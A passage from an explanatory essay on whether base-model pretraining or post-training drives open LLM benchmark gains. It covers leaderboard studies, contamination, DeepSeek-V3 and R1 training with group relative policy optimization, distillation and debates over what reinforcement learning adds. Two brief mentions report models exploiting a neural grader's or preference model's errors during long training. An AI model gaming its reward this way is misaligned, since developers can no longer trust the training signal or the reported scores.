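| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about long texts | 53.5% | Small | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Small | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues tested the curve's stability by dividing the leaderboard's models into four periods, one up to June 2024 and one for each of the next three quarters. They fitted the curve to one period and measured the share of models in the next period that fell below it. On four of the six benchmarks, that share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

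Those two points refer to a share of models, so the result does not mean that attainable scores moved by less than two points. The test is also easier to pass than it sounds, because a share cannot exceed 100% and even a curve placed far too high would miss the target by only two points. The result does show that no more than about 4% of newer models beat the old boundary on these benchmarks. The pinball loss, which would have risen for a curve placed much too high, also stayed steady from one period to the next.

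More flexible curves did no better on later models. A flat line that ignored compute did worse, with a loss about 26% higher. Much of the loss comes from mediocre fine-tunes far below any sensible boundary, so the 26% doesn't measure how much of the score the base model decides. Zhang and colleagues compared periods only at amounts of compute that both periods covered, so they didn't test whether the stability they found extends to a new base model larger than any before it.

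The same data suggest that not everyone moves on when a better base model appears. Zhang and colleagues list 633 models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with more than 100 in every period. In the first quarter of 2025, almost a year after its release, Llama 3 8B still had 197 new entries, more than any other base model. Its direct successor, Llama 3.1 8B, had 50. Some of the 197 may be older models that people submitted late, but most probably are not.

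### Post-training adds more on some tests than on others

Zhang and colleagues also compared official base models with the boundary for post-trained models. The base models were already close to it on MMLU-Pro but far below it on IFEval and MATH Level 5. This agrees with the 2023 experiments, in which fine-tuning did little for broad knowledge.

Base models with more pretraining compute sometimes scored lower than those with less, but after post-training this happened much less often among the top scorers. A base model's score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will score after fine-tuning, and its pretraining compute is a better one. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the six benchmarks to a few underlying factors, the first three explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with compute.

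The argument for large gains from post-training is older than these data. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published experiments on ways of improving a finished model. Their list was broad. Besides fine-tuning, it included better prompts, tools such as a web browser, programs that let a model work through a task in steps, and methods for choosing among many candidate answers. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they asked how much more pretraining would have had the same effect:

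1. Take a model pretrained with compute $C$.
2. Apply the improvement and measure the new score.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the improvement would need to reach that score.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

Google made Minerva by fine-tuning its PaLM models on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, using a cleaning method that kept the mathematical notation intact. On the MATH benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the untuned 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which had taken about 67 times as much compute to pretrain as the 8-billion-parameter PaLM. Fine-tuning therefore improved the MATH score by more than a 67-fold increase in pretraining compute would have. On school arithmetic and the science part of MMLU, the same fine-tuning was equivalent to only about a 5-fold increase.

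Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. The fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as pretraining, though Minerva's cost about 10%, far more than a hobbyist could afford. InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, had a gain of more than 3,900 when people judged how well it followed instructions, and more than 130 on three other benchmarks. On many others, the training brought no improvement (a gain of 1).

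Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure, and some of the largest are misleading. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 measures human preference, which is what its training optimised for. The ratio also becomes enormous when extra pretraining barely helps on a test, because matching almost any improvement through pretraining would then take a huge amount of compute. When they fitted a simple trend to Minerva's results, they got a gain of 1.2 million on MATH from fine-tuning together with majority voting (sampling many answers and submitting the most common one). They considered some of these estimates implausibly high.

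One of their cases, Microsoft's Orca, closely resembles what the leaderboard's fine-tuners were doing. Orca was a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on detailed explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. It roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests, which implied a gain of about 10. But OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training compute, and 10 is the middle of a guess that runs from 4 to 24. Orca's training was also distillation, which needs a stronger teacher model.

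Even if the estimates are much too high, these gains are too large to ignore, and they appear mostly where Zhang and colleagues later found them, in instruction-following and mathematics. The base model can still play a large role, because the two studies make different comparisons. A compute-equivalent gain measures the difference between a model with an improvement and one without it, but nearly every serious entrant on a leaderboard has the popular improvements. Once they all use the same instruction data, it raises every score and no longer separates them, while the differences between their base models remain. The best derivatives at a given time can therefore rank largely by base model even if post-training produced much of the improvement since the previous year.

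### How small models became good at mathematics

Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate model to see what a small model could achieve over time. It replaces compute with size and release date:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha + \beta x + \phi(t) + \delta g + \theta x g$$

Here $q$ is again the score that 2% of models exceed, $x$ is the logarithm of the number of parameters, and $\phi(t)$ is a smooth trend over time. The switch $g$ is 0 for earlier models and 1 for later ones, so the effect of size can change from $\beta$ to $\beta + \theta$.

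For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The fitted size effects, assuming natural logarithms, imply that moving from 13 to 70 billion parameters would then add about 4 points on MATH Level 5, where little room was left to improve, and about 18 on MMLU-Pro. Small models still know much less than large ones, however good their post-training is.

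The rise to 94% seems to contradict another result in the same paper. When Zhang and colleagues tested models from outside the leaderboard, the boundary on MATH Level 5 had advanced mainly for base models with a lot of pretraining compute, with little sign of improvement for those with the least.

The explanation is that a small model can use a lot of compute. By the usual rule, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens took $6 \times 13 \times 10^9 \times 2 \times 10^{12} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A model with 14 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens takes

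$$6 \times 14 \times 10^9 \times 36 \times 10^{12} \approx 3 \times 10^{24}$$

That is about 19 times as much compute, and more than three times what the largest Llama 2 needed. The two models are similar in size, but the second used far more compute, which puts it in the range where the boundary did advance. The success of small models in mathematics is therefore partly due to very long pretraining, and it arrived with new base models.

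Compute doesn't account for all of it. The boundary in mathematics also moved among models with similar compute, and the compute figure leaves out the reinforcement learning that developers were using by 2025 to train models to reason. The 94% is the end point of a fitted trend, so the next good 13-billion-parameter model may score higher or lower.

### Which models people submit, and what those models have seen

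The leaderboard's models are not a random sample. Vake and colleagues assumed that people submitted models they thought could compete, so failed experiments are mostly missing. This makes fine-tuning look more reliable than it is. The cutoff for the top 2% is less affected by these missing models than an average is, but it still depends on what else people submit. If half of the entries were careless experiments with no chance of a high score, the top 2% of all entries would be the top 4% of the serious ones.

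The 2,400 extra models provide a partial check because none of them had been on the leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues chose most of them by their number of likes on Hugging Face, which is a different kind of selection. The boundaries from the leaderboard still held for these models, again with mathematics as the main exception, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, is harder to rule out. Ignoring the top 2% protects against a few cheats, but it doesn't help if many people fine-tune on the same leaked dataset, or if the questions were in the base model's training data. The first version of the leaderboard looks especially doubtful. Zhang and colleagues also split its results into four periods, and found large early jumps on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. By the third period all six benchmarks had levelled off, and on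 every one except MMLU, more pretraining compute brought little or no gain. They suspected that the tests were too old or badly contaminated. Vake and colleagues averaged these same scores, so some of the 10 to 15% that fine-tuners gained may reflect very little improvement outside the leaderboard.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for contamination in leading models, including closed ones. They predicted each model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition (AIME) from its score on an older test, then checked whether models released after the competition beat their predictions. These models did slightly better than predicted, but with 90 models the difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.15$). This is mildly reassuring about the large developers, but it is weak evidence about people who fine-tune small models to climb a leaderboard.

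A developer can also prepare a model for a test without seeing the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. For example, a developer can mix multiple-choice questions into the pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that leads to the best benchmark scores. They consider this legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons unfair when some developers do more of it than others.

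Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, split at November 2023, roughly when developers began to report training on data that resembles benchmark tasks. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and about 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a lot and newer ones only a little. The lead shrank to half a point on both tests, while models with more pretraining compute still scored higher.

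Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, only older models received the practice, and they gained a lead of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K over the same models without it, similar to the real lead of the newer models. The second used ARC and HellaSwag questions in two formats. Newer models had no advantage under the usual scoring, which picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation, but they had a large advantage when the same questions appeared as multiple choice in the style of MMLU. If the newer models had memorised the answers, we would expect them to do better in both formats.

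This suggests that fine-tuners on the first leaderboard may simply have given base models practice in answering benchmark questions, which later developers included from the start. LLaMA and Mistral 7B, the base models that Vake and colleagues found to have improved most, both came out before November 2023. The small gains on Phi would also fit this explanation if Microsoft had already given it that practice.

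Findings by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues lend support to the claim that the base model decides most of the result. Pretraining compute predicted scores better after models were fine-tuned on the same task data than before. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they compared raw base models with the best post-trained ones. Fine-tuning seems to remove accidental differences in preparation, so the remaining differences depend more on pretraining.

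The correction also has limits. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that rankings on reasoning tasks can depend heavily on the choice of practice data. The practice set for MMLU is mostly reading comprehension, while MMLU tests general knowledge. The equalising effect is therefore more convincing as a claim about these two benchmarks than as a general law.

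### Compute or date

Newer base models usually have more pretraining compute, so it is easy to credit compute with improvements that came from better data or methods. In April 2024, just before the release of Llama 3, Nathan Lambert plotted open base models' MMLU scores against their training compute in *The end of the "best open LLM"*, published on Interconnects. The first two generations of Llama lay close to a single line, and he concluded that most of the gains in open models until then came purely from more compute. But the models of 2024 also scored higher than their predecessors at equal compute. Lambert read this as real progress, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would attribute much of it to training on the kind of task the test uses.

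The compute figures are uncertain for some of the most popular base models. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from Mistral AI, passes each token through about 13 billion parameters and scored about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Lambert assumed, based on rumour, that it was trained on 10 trillion tokens. That gives $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, almost the same as Llama 2, so the similar scores are unsurprising. With 2 trillion tokens, Mixtral would have used a fifth as much compute and would be a clear exception to the idea that compute determines scores. The second version of the leaderboard includes 288 derivatives of Mistral 7B, from the same company, so a wrong guess about one training run can move many points on the chart.

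Splitting the data into periods, as Zhang and colleagues did, reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the first quarter of 2025, people were submitting derivatives of Llama 2 alongside derivatives of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released more than a year later. The two base models differ in data and training methods as well as compute, and a curve with compute as its only input cannot separate the effects of these differences. When the boundary in mathematics moved, it could have been because people fine-tuned old base models better or because they started from better base models trained with the same amount of compute.

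Comparing derivatives of one base model over time would separate these causes, because its pretraining stays fixed while fine-tuning methods and data change. Llama 3 8B would suit this comparison well, with more than 100 derivatives in each of the four periods, but Zhang and colleagues grouped models by compute rather than by base model. If the top 2% of Llama 3 8B derivatives scored much higher in early 2025 than in mid-2024, pretraining could not be the reason.

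## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: large gains without a new base model

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, came close to running this comparison on a base model of its own. In December 2024 it published DeepSeek-V3 as both a base model and a chat model. A month later it published R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base. The two finished models share the same pretraining, so the difference between them has to come from post-training. DeepSeek then kept building on V3 for another year, which also shows how long such gains can continue.

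### The V3 base model

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and each token passes through 37 billion of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule this takes

$$6 \times 37 \times 10^9 \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, about four times as many as the largest Llama 2. The pretraining used 2.66 million GPU-hours, or $5.3 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Post-training the chat model took only 5,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.2% of the total. These figures leave out earlier research and test runs, so they understate what V3 cost to develop.

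The chat model scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination for strong high-school students. Each year's AIME has 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can easily mark them. Reinforcement learning had already contributed to this score, because DeepSeek had distilled some reasoning ability into the chat model from an early R1-series model.

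### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, which had no supervised fine-tuning at all. As *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes, each training step had four parts:

1. The model answered 32 questions, 16 times each, writing out its reasoning before the final answer.
2. A program marked the answers. In mathematics it compared the final result with a reference answer, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for keeping to the required format.
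3. The software compared each answer's reward with those of the other 15 answers to the same question.
4. The update made answers that beat their group's average more probable and the others less probable.

The comparison within the group is the core of the method, which DeepSeek calls group relative policy optimization. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ out of $G$ answers, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

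If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward, excluding the format reward, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$ and each wrong one has $-0.58$. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and the others have $-0.26$, so a rare success has a stronger effect on the weights. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

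The update then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a set limit in one go. The last term is a small penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

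The older standard method trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is difficult when the model may later correct its own mistakes. The group average replaces this second network. DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning, because models in long training runs learn to exploit a grader's errors.

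DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, using about 5.3 million sampled answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped.

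Guo and colleagues used AIME as their main validation set while developing the method, so they may have made choices that happened to suit it. They also admit that their filters could not catch paraphrased test questions in the training data. The best check is AIME 2025, which was held after R1's release. The finished R1 solved 75% of its problems and V3's chat model solved 22%, so the gain was real.

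### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and often mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained R1 in stages, using R1-Zero to produce the first training examples. The table shows three of the scores Guo and colleagues report for each stage. The Codeforces score is a rating in programming contests, and AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

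| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on thousands of cleaned-up reasoning examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned again, on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 |
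| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 |

DeepSeek produced about 600,000 of the 800,000 examples by sampling answers from the model after its first round of reinforcement learning and keeping the correct ones. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. In the last stage, a model trained on preferences scored answers to general prompts, but DeepSeek used it only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training on its scores led R1 to exploit them.

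R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. The later training stages mainly made the model's answers more readable and the model more pleasant to use, though they also improved its programming. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, R1-Zero scored higher, at 75.8% to R1's 71.5%.

The whole process took 147,000 GPU-hours, about $294,000 at the same rental price, not counting experiments on smaller models. That is 5.5% of what DeepSeek spent on pretraining V3, and roughly 30 times what it spent on post-training the V3 chat model. A university lab could not easily pay for it, but many companies could, and V3's base weights had been public since December.

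The strongest earlier open-weight model in the paper's comparisons was Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 50.0% on AIME 2024. R1 therefore raised the best open-weight score by about 30 points, to roughly the level of OpenAI's o1, using a base model that was already public. Such a large gain by a derivative counts against the view that the open-weight lead changes hands only with new base models. In defence of that view, V3 was only a month old and R1 came from the same developer.

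The result also depended heavily on the base model. Guo and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers grew longer but repetitive. Large gains appeared only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. Size is probably not the only reason, because Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after training with the same method, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. V3's pretraining data also contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so its base model had already been trained on many examples of written-out reasoning.

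### Distilling R1 into smaller models

Together with R1, DeepSeek published six smaller models made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to these smaller models. On AIME 2024, the Qwen versions scored 28.9% with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion, 69.7% with 14 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. The Llama versions scored 50.4% with 8 billion and 70.0% with 70 billion.

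The starting model made a large difference, even though all the models learned from the same teacher and the same examples. Size mattered most, but in mathematics the 32-billion-parameter Qwen beat a Llama more than twice its size, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen had an advantage because it came from Alibaba's line of mathematics models. On GPQA Diamond, which requires more knowledge, the largest Llama beat the largest Qwen by 65.2% to 62.1%.

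To test whether the 32-billion-parameter model could have reached the same level without distillation, Guo and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the Qwen2.5-32B base model for more than 10,000 steps, using questions in mathematics, code and science. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version, and also scored lower on every other benchmark they reported. A plausible reason is that a smaller model rarely finds a good solution to a hard problem by chance, so it has few successes to learn from, whereas R1's answers contain worked solutions it can copy.

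The comparison leaves out the compute needed to produce R1. Once a teacher model exists, distilling it takes very little compute. The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and two or three passes over them take less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain Qwen2.5-32B. But the distilled model didn't overtake R1, and Guo and colleagues expected that further advances might need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

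On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored only 7 points above its 32-billion-parameter student but 40 points above V3's chat model. In competition mathematics, then, two derivatives of one base model differed far more than the best derivatives of two base models did. V3 is much larger than the student's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, but the two are much closer in training compute, which was the best predictor of leaderboard scores. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter model used about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, nearly the same as V3. The small gap between R1 and its student therefore doesn't show that pretraining hardly matters.

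### s1, LIMO and the open reproductions

DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its method, but did not release the training data or code. Other researchers soon began trying to reproduce the result. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes an AI researcher who called R1 "quite influential" and thought it might have inspired almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models.

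Many of these projects used Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, which makes them fairly easy to compare:

| Model | Training added to Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's direct run | Reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | 47.0 |
| DAPO | Reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems | 50 |
| s1 | Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 56.7 |
| LIMO | Fine-tuning on 817 examples | 57.1 |
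| OpenThinker | Fine-tuning on 114,000 examples | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 72.6 |

Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and other institutions made s1 in early 2025. They chose 1,000 difficult and varied questions from a pool of 59,000 and had one of Google's Gemini models write out the reasoning. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. This raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%.

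LIMO, by Ye and colleagues, used even fewer examples and took its name and argument from LIMA, the 2023 experiment with 1,000 chat examples. They argue that a model pretrained on enough mathematics needs only a few good demonstrations to reason through hard problems. Their best evidence came from repeating the fine-tune on Qwen1.5, an older Alibaba model of the same size, which reached only about 10% on AIME 2024. The demonstrations were the same, so the difference of almost 50 points between the two fine-tuned models came from the starting models. This is much stronger evidence than LIMA's that the base model determines the result, because AIME answers are graded only on correctness, not style.

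OpenThinker, from the Open Thoughts project, was trained on R1's answers. DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, improved the reinforcement learning and slightly beat DeepSeek's direct run in about half as many steps. That suggests DeepSeek's 47.0% was not the limit of what reinforcement learning could achieve with this model, though DAPO still scored well below the distilled versions.

Small differences in the table mean little, because one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, the groups tested their models in different ways, and s1, LIMO and OpenThinker started from Alibaba's instruction-tuned version while both reinforcement learning runs started from the raw base. The broad pattern is clearer, with about 800 examples bringing the model to 57% and a thousand times as many adding about 15 points. All the fine-tunes relied on reasoning written by stronger models, so they transferred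 an existing ability to a cheaper model and did not raise the best open-weight score above R1's.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

R1-Zero solved far more problems on the first attempt than the V3 base model did. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If it only improves reliability, the base model limits what post-training can achieve, and once post-training reaches that limit, the next large gain requires more pretraining.

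The usual way to test this is to give each model many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate on the easier problem to 90% but lowers it to zero on the harder one, average accuracy on a single try (pass@1) rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 tries, however, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the easier one.

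Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Across tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when both had few attempts, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had many. Distillation, however, could extend the range of problems a model solved, because it brought in reasoning from the teacher.

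*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why we might expect this. The model learns from its own sampled answers, so when every sample fails on a problem, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce. Those are the problems on which it would need to learn something new. DeepSeek later faced the same limit when it created synthetic tasks for training agents, and it kept only those that its model had solved at least once in 100 attempts.

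With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck. Someone who picked AIME answers at random would hit the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time, and a model's guesses are better than random. Yue and colleagues read samples of the reasoning on the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of the problems solved, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result. A more practical objection is that people usually want one good answer and have no way of picking it out of 256. The extra attempts can still help where a program can check the answers, as in much of coding.

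ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed on every attempt. The largest gains came on tasks where the starting model was weak, such as unfamiliar logic puzzles. In mathematics, where it was already strong, performance over many attempts often stayed level or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found. Because the starting model had already learned from R1, ProRL doesn't directly show what long training can add to a raw base model.

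The curriculum study also argues that the limit comes from the standard training method and that better-organised training can raise it. The obvious way is to present easier problems first, so that the model has some successes to build on when it reaches harder ones. If this works on large models, the ceiling set by the base model is less fixed than Yue and colleagues' results suggest.

Counting solved problems more carefully will help, but it cannot settle the question alone. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) draws 256 answers to each problem before and after training and reports which problems the model newly solved and which it forgot. This is more informative than an average, which can hide losses when gains offset them. But a model that solves a problem once in 500 tries has a 60% chance of failing all 256, so the base model could probably already solve some of the "newly solved" problems occasionally.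 The models in that study are also much smaller than V3, with between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters.

Both sides can be right about different tasks. When pretraining covered a subject well, as with mathematics, reinforcement learning seems mostly to make the model's existing abilities more reliable. Long reinforcement learning runs can probably teach the model something new on tasks it has rarely seen. There is little evidence for V3, because Guo and colleagues report that R1 solves 90.0% of AIME 2024 problems within 64 attempts but don't give the same figure for the base model.

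### Random rewards and the Qwen models

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when its training rewards didn't favor correct answers. Random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Rewarding only the format, or even wrong answers, also produced large gains. Such rewards mostly failed to improve Llama models or the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models.

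A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something the model already had. Shao and colleagues pointed to the Qwen models' tendency to solve problems by writing code, even when they can't run it. This helps them, and they did it more often after any kind of training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes instead that the training prompts the model to retrieve answers it memorised in pretraining. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that with clipped updates, random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, meaning how widely it spreads its choices among possible next tokens. If the model's most likely approach happens to be a good one, concentrating on it raises the score.

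The contrast between Qwen and the others may partly reflect how far pretraining had gone. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied the same training to checkpoints the Allen Institute saved while making OLMo 2, and tested them on synthetic school-arithmetic problems. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards, and later ones improved only with correct rewards. Some runs that started from checkpoints saved during mid-training, a late phase of pretraining with more selective data, reached high accuracy with random rewards too. This is good evidence that pretraining determines how much reinforcement learning can achieve, because the model and the method stayed the same while the amount of pretraining changed.

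All this should make us sceptical of the many 2025 papers that tested a new training method only on Qwen and reported a gain of 10 or 20 points. It casts much less doubt on R1's results, because DeepSeek used a different base model and R1 did well on a contest held after its release, where memorised answers could not have helped.

### A year of releases on one pretraining run

*Assembly of Experts* (2025) lists six models with V3's architecture that DeepSeek had released by the end of May 2025: V3, R1-Zero, R1, V3-0324 (an improved chat model from March), Prover-V2 (for formal mathematical proofs) and R1-0528 (an update of R1). According to DeepSeek's release notes, V3-0324 and R1-0528 still used the base model of December 2024. Four months of further work on post-training halved R1's error rate on AIME 2025, where R1-0528 scored 87.5%.

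DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025. This time it continued pretraining the V3 base on about 840 billion more tokens, mainly to help the model handle long documents. In reasoning mode, V3.1 scored 88.4% on AIME 2025, hardly more than R1-0528.

According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), DeepSeek continued the pretraining again from the last version of V3.1 to add sparse attention. In ordinary attention, each token is compared with every earlier token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. In V3.2, a small extra component first selects the 2,048 earlier tokens that seem most relevant, and the full comparison covers only those. At the maximum length of 128,000 tokens, that is about one in 64. DeepSeek first trained the new component alone on 2.1 billion tokens, then trained the whole model on 944 billion. Together with V3.1's additions, this brings the extra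 pretraining to about 12% of V3's original 14.8 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek's experimental V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, gives a good test of how much this second continuation added, because it had the same post-training as the final V3.1. The two performed about equally on benchmarks and in the votes of human users. The additional pretraining made the model cheaper to run on long texts but not noticeably more capable, though it may have made up for some loss from ignoring most of the text. The final V3.2, released in December, has the same architecture as V3.2-Exp, and DeepSeek credits its reasoning gains to more reinforcement learning.

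That training cost more than 10% as much as pretraining, up from 5.5% for R1. DeepSeek trained separate specialists from the V3.2 base for six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. It used their answers to teach a single model, which then had further reinforcement learning across all fields. The single model came close to each specialist even before that last stage. In 2023, Sernau had expected outsiders' separate improvements to add up on one base model. DeepSeek did something similar by distilling the specialists instead of adding their weight changes together, but one company with a great deal of compute did all the work.

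| | V3 chat, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 22 | 75 | 93.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | 82.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 49.2 | 73.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 84.0 | 85.0 |

A variant of V3.2 called Speciale, which DeepSeek allowed to reason at greater length, scored 96.0% on AIME 2025 and 85.7% on GPQA Diamond.

On AIME, three quarters of the rise came in the first month. This fits the claim that derivatives gain most soon after a release, although scores had little room left to rise. By contrast, on SWE-bench Verified, which measures whether models can fix real faults in published software, only 7 of the 31 points came with R1 and the other 24 came later. The two reports used different software to run this test, which explains some of the difference, but probably not most of it. Guo and colleagues had explained that R1 had little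 reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and they predicted that later versions would improve. By V3.2, DeepSeek was training on almost 25,000 software engineering tasks. A forecaster who assumed after R1 that V3 could not be improved much further would have missed this large gain, which came with almost the same pretraining.

MMLU-Pro, the test that depends most on general knowledge, rose by one point between R1 and V3.2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* acknowledges that the model still has less world knowledge than the leading closed models, and attributes this to less total training compute. DeepSeek proposed more pretraining to address the gap, and released its next major model, V4, in 2026.

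## Releases the community did not adopt: Stable Diffusion 2 and 3, and Llama 4

DeepSeek gained a great deal from pretraining it had already done. But sometimes a developer pretrains a new model and publishes the weights, and most people keep using the old one. The clearest examples come from image generation, where hobbyists gathered around Stable Diffusion half a year before LLaMA came out.

### How tools accumulated on Stable Diffusion 1.5

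Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from pictures. To make a picture, the software starts with random noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise each time. A second network, the text encoder, turns the user's prompt into vectors that steer the process. The main network works on a compressed grid of 64 by 64 cells instead of 512 by 512 pixels, so it runs on a home graphics card. The start-up Stability AI introduced the model in August 2022, and version 1.5 followed in October.

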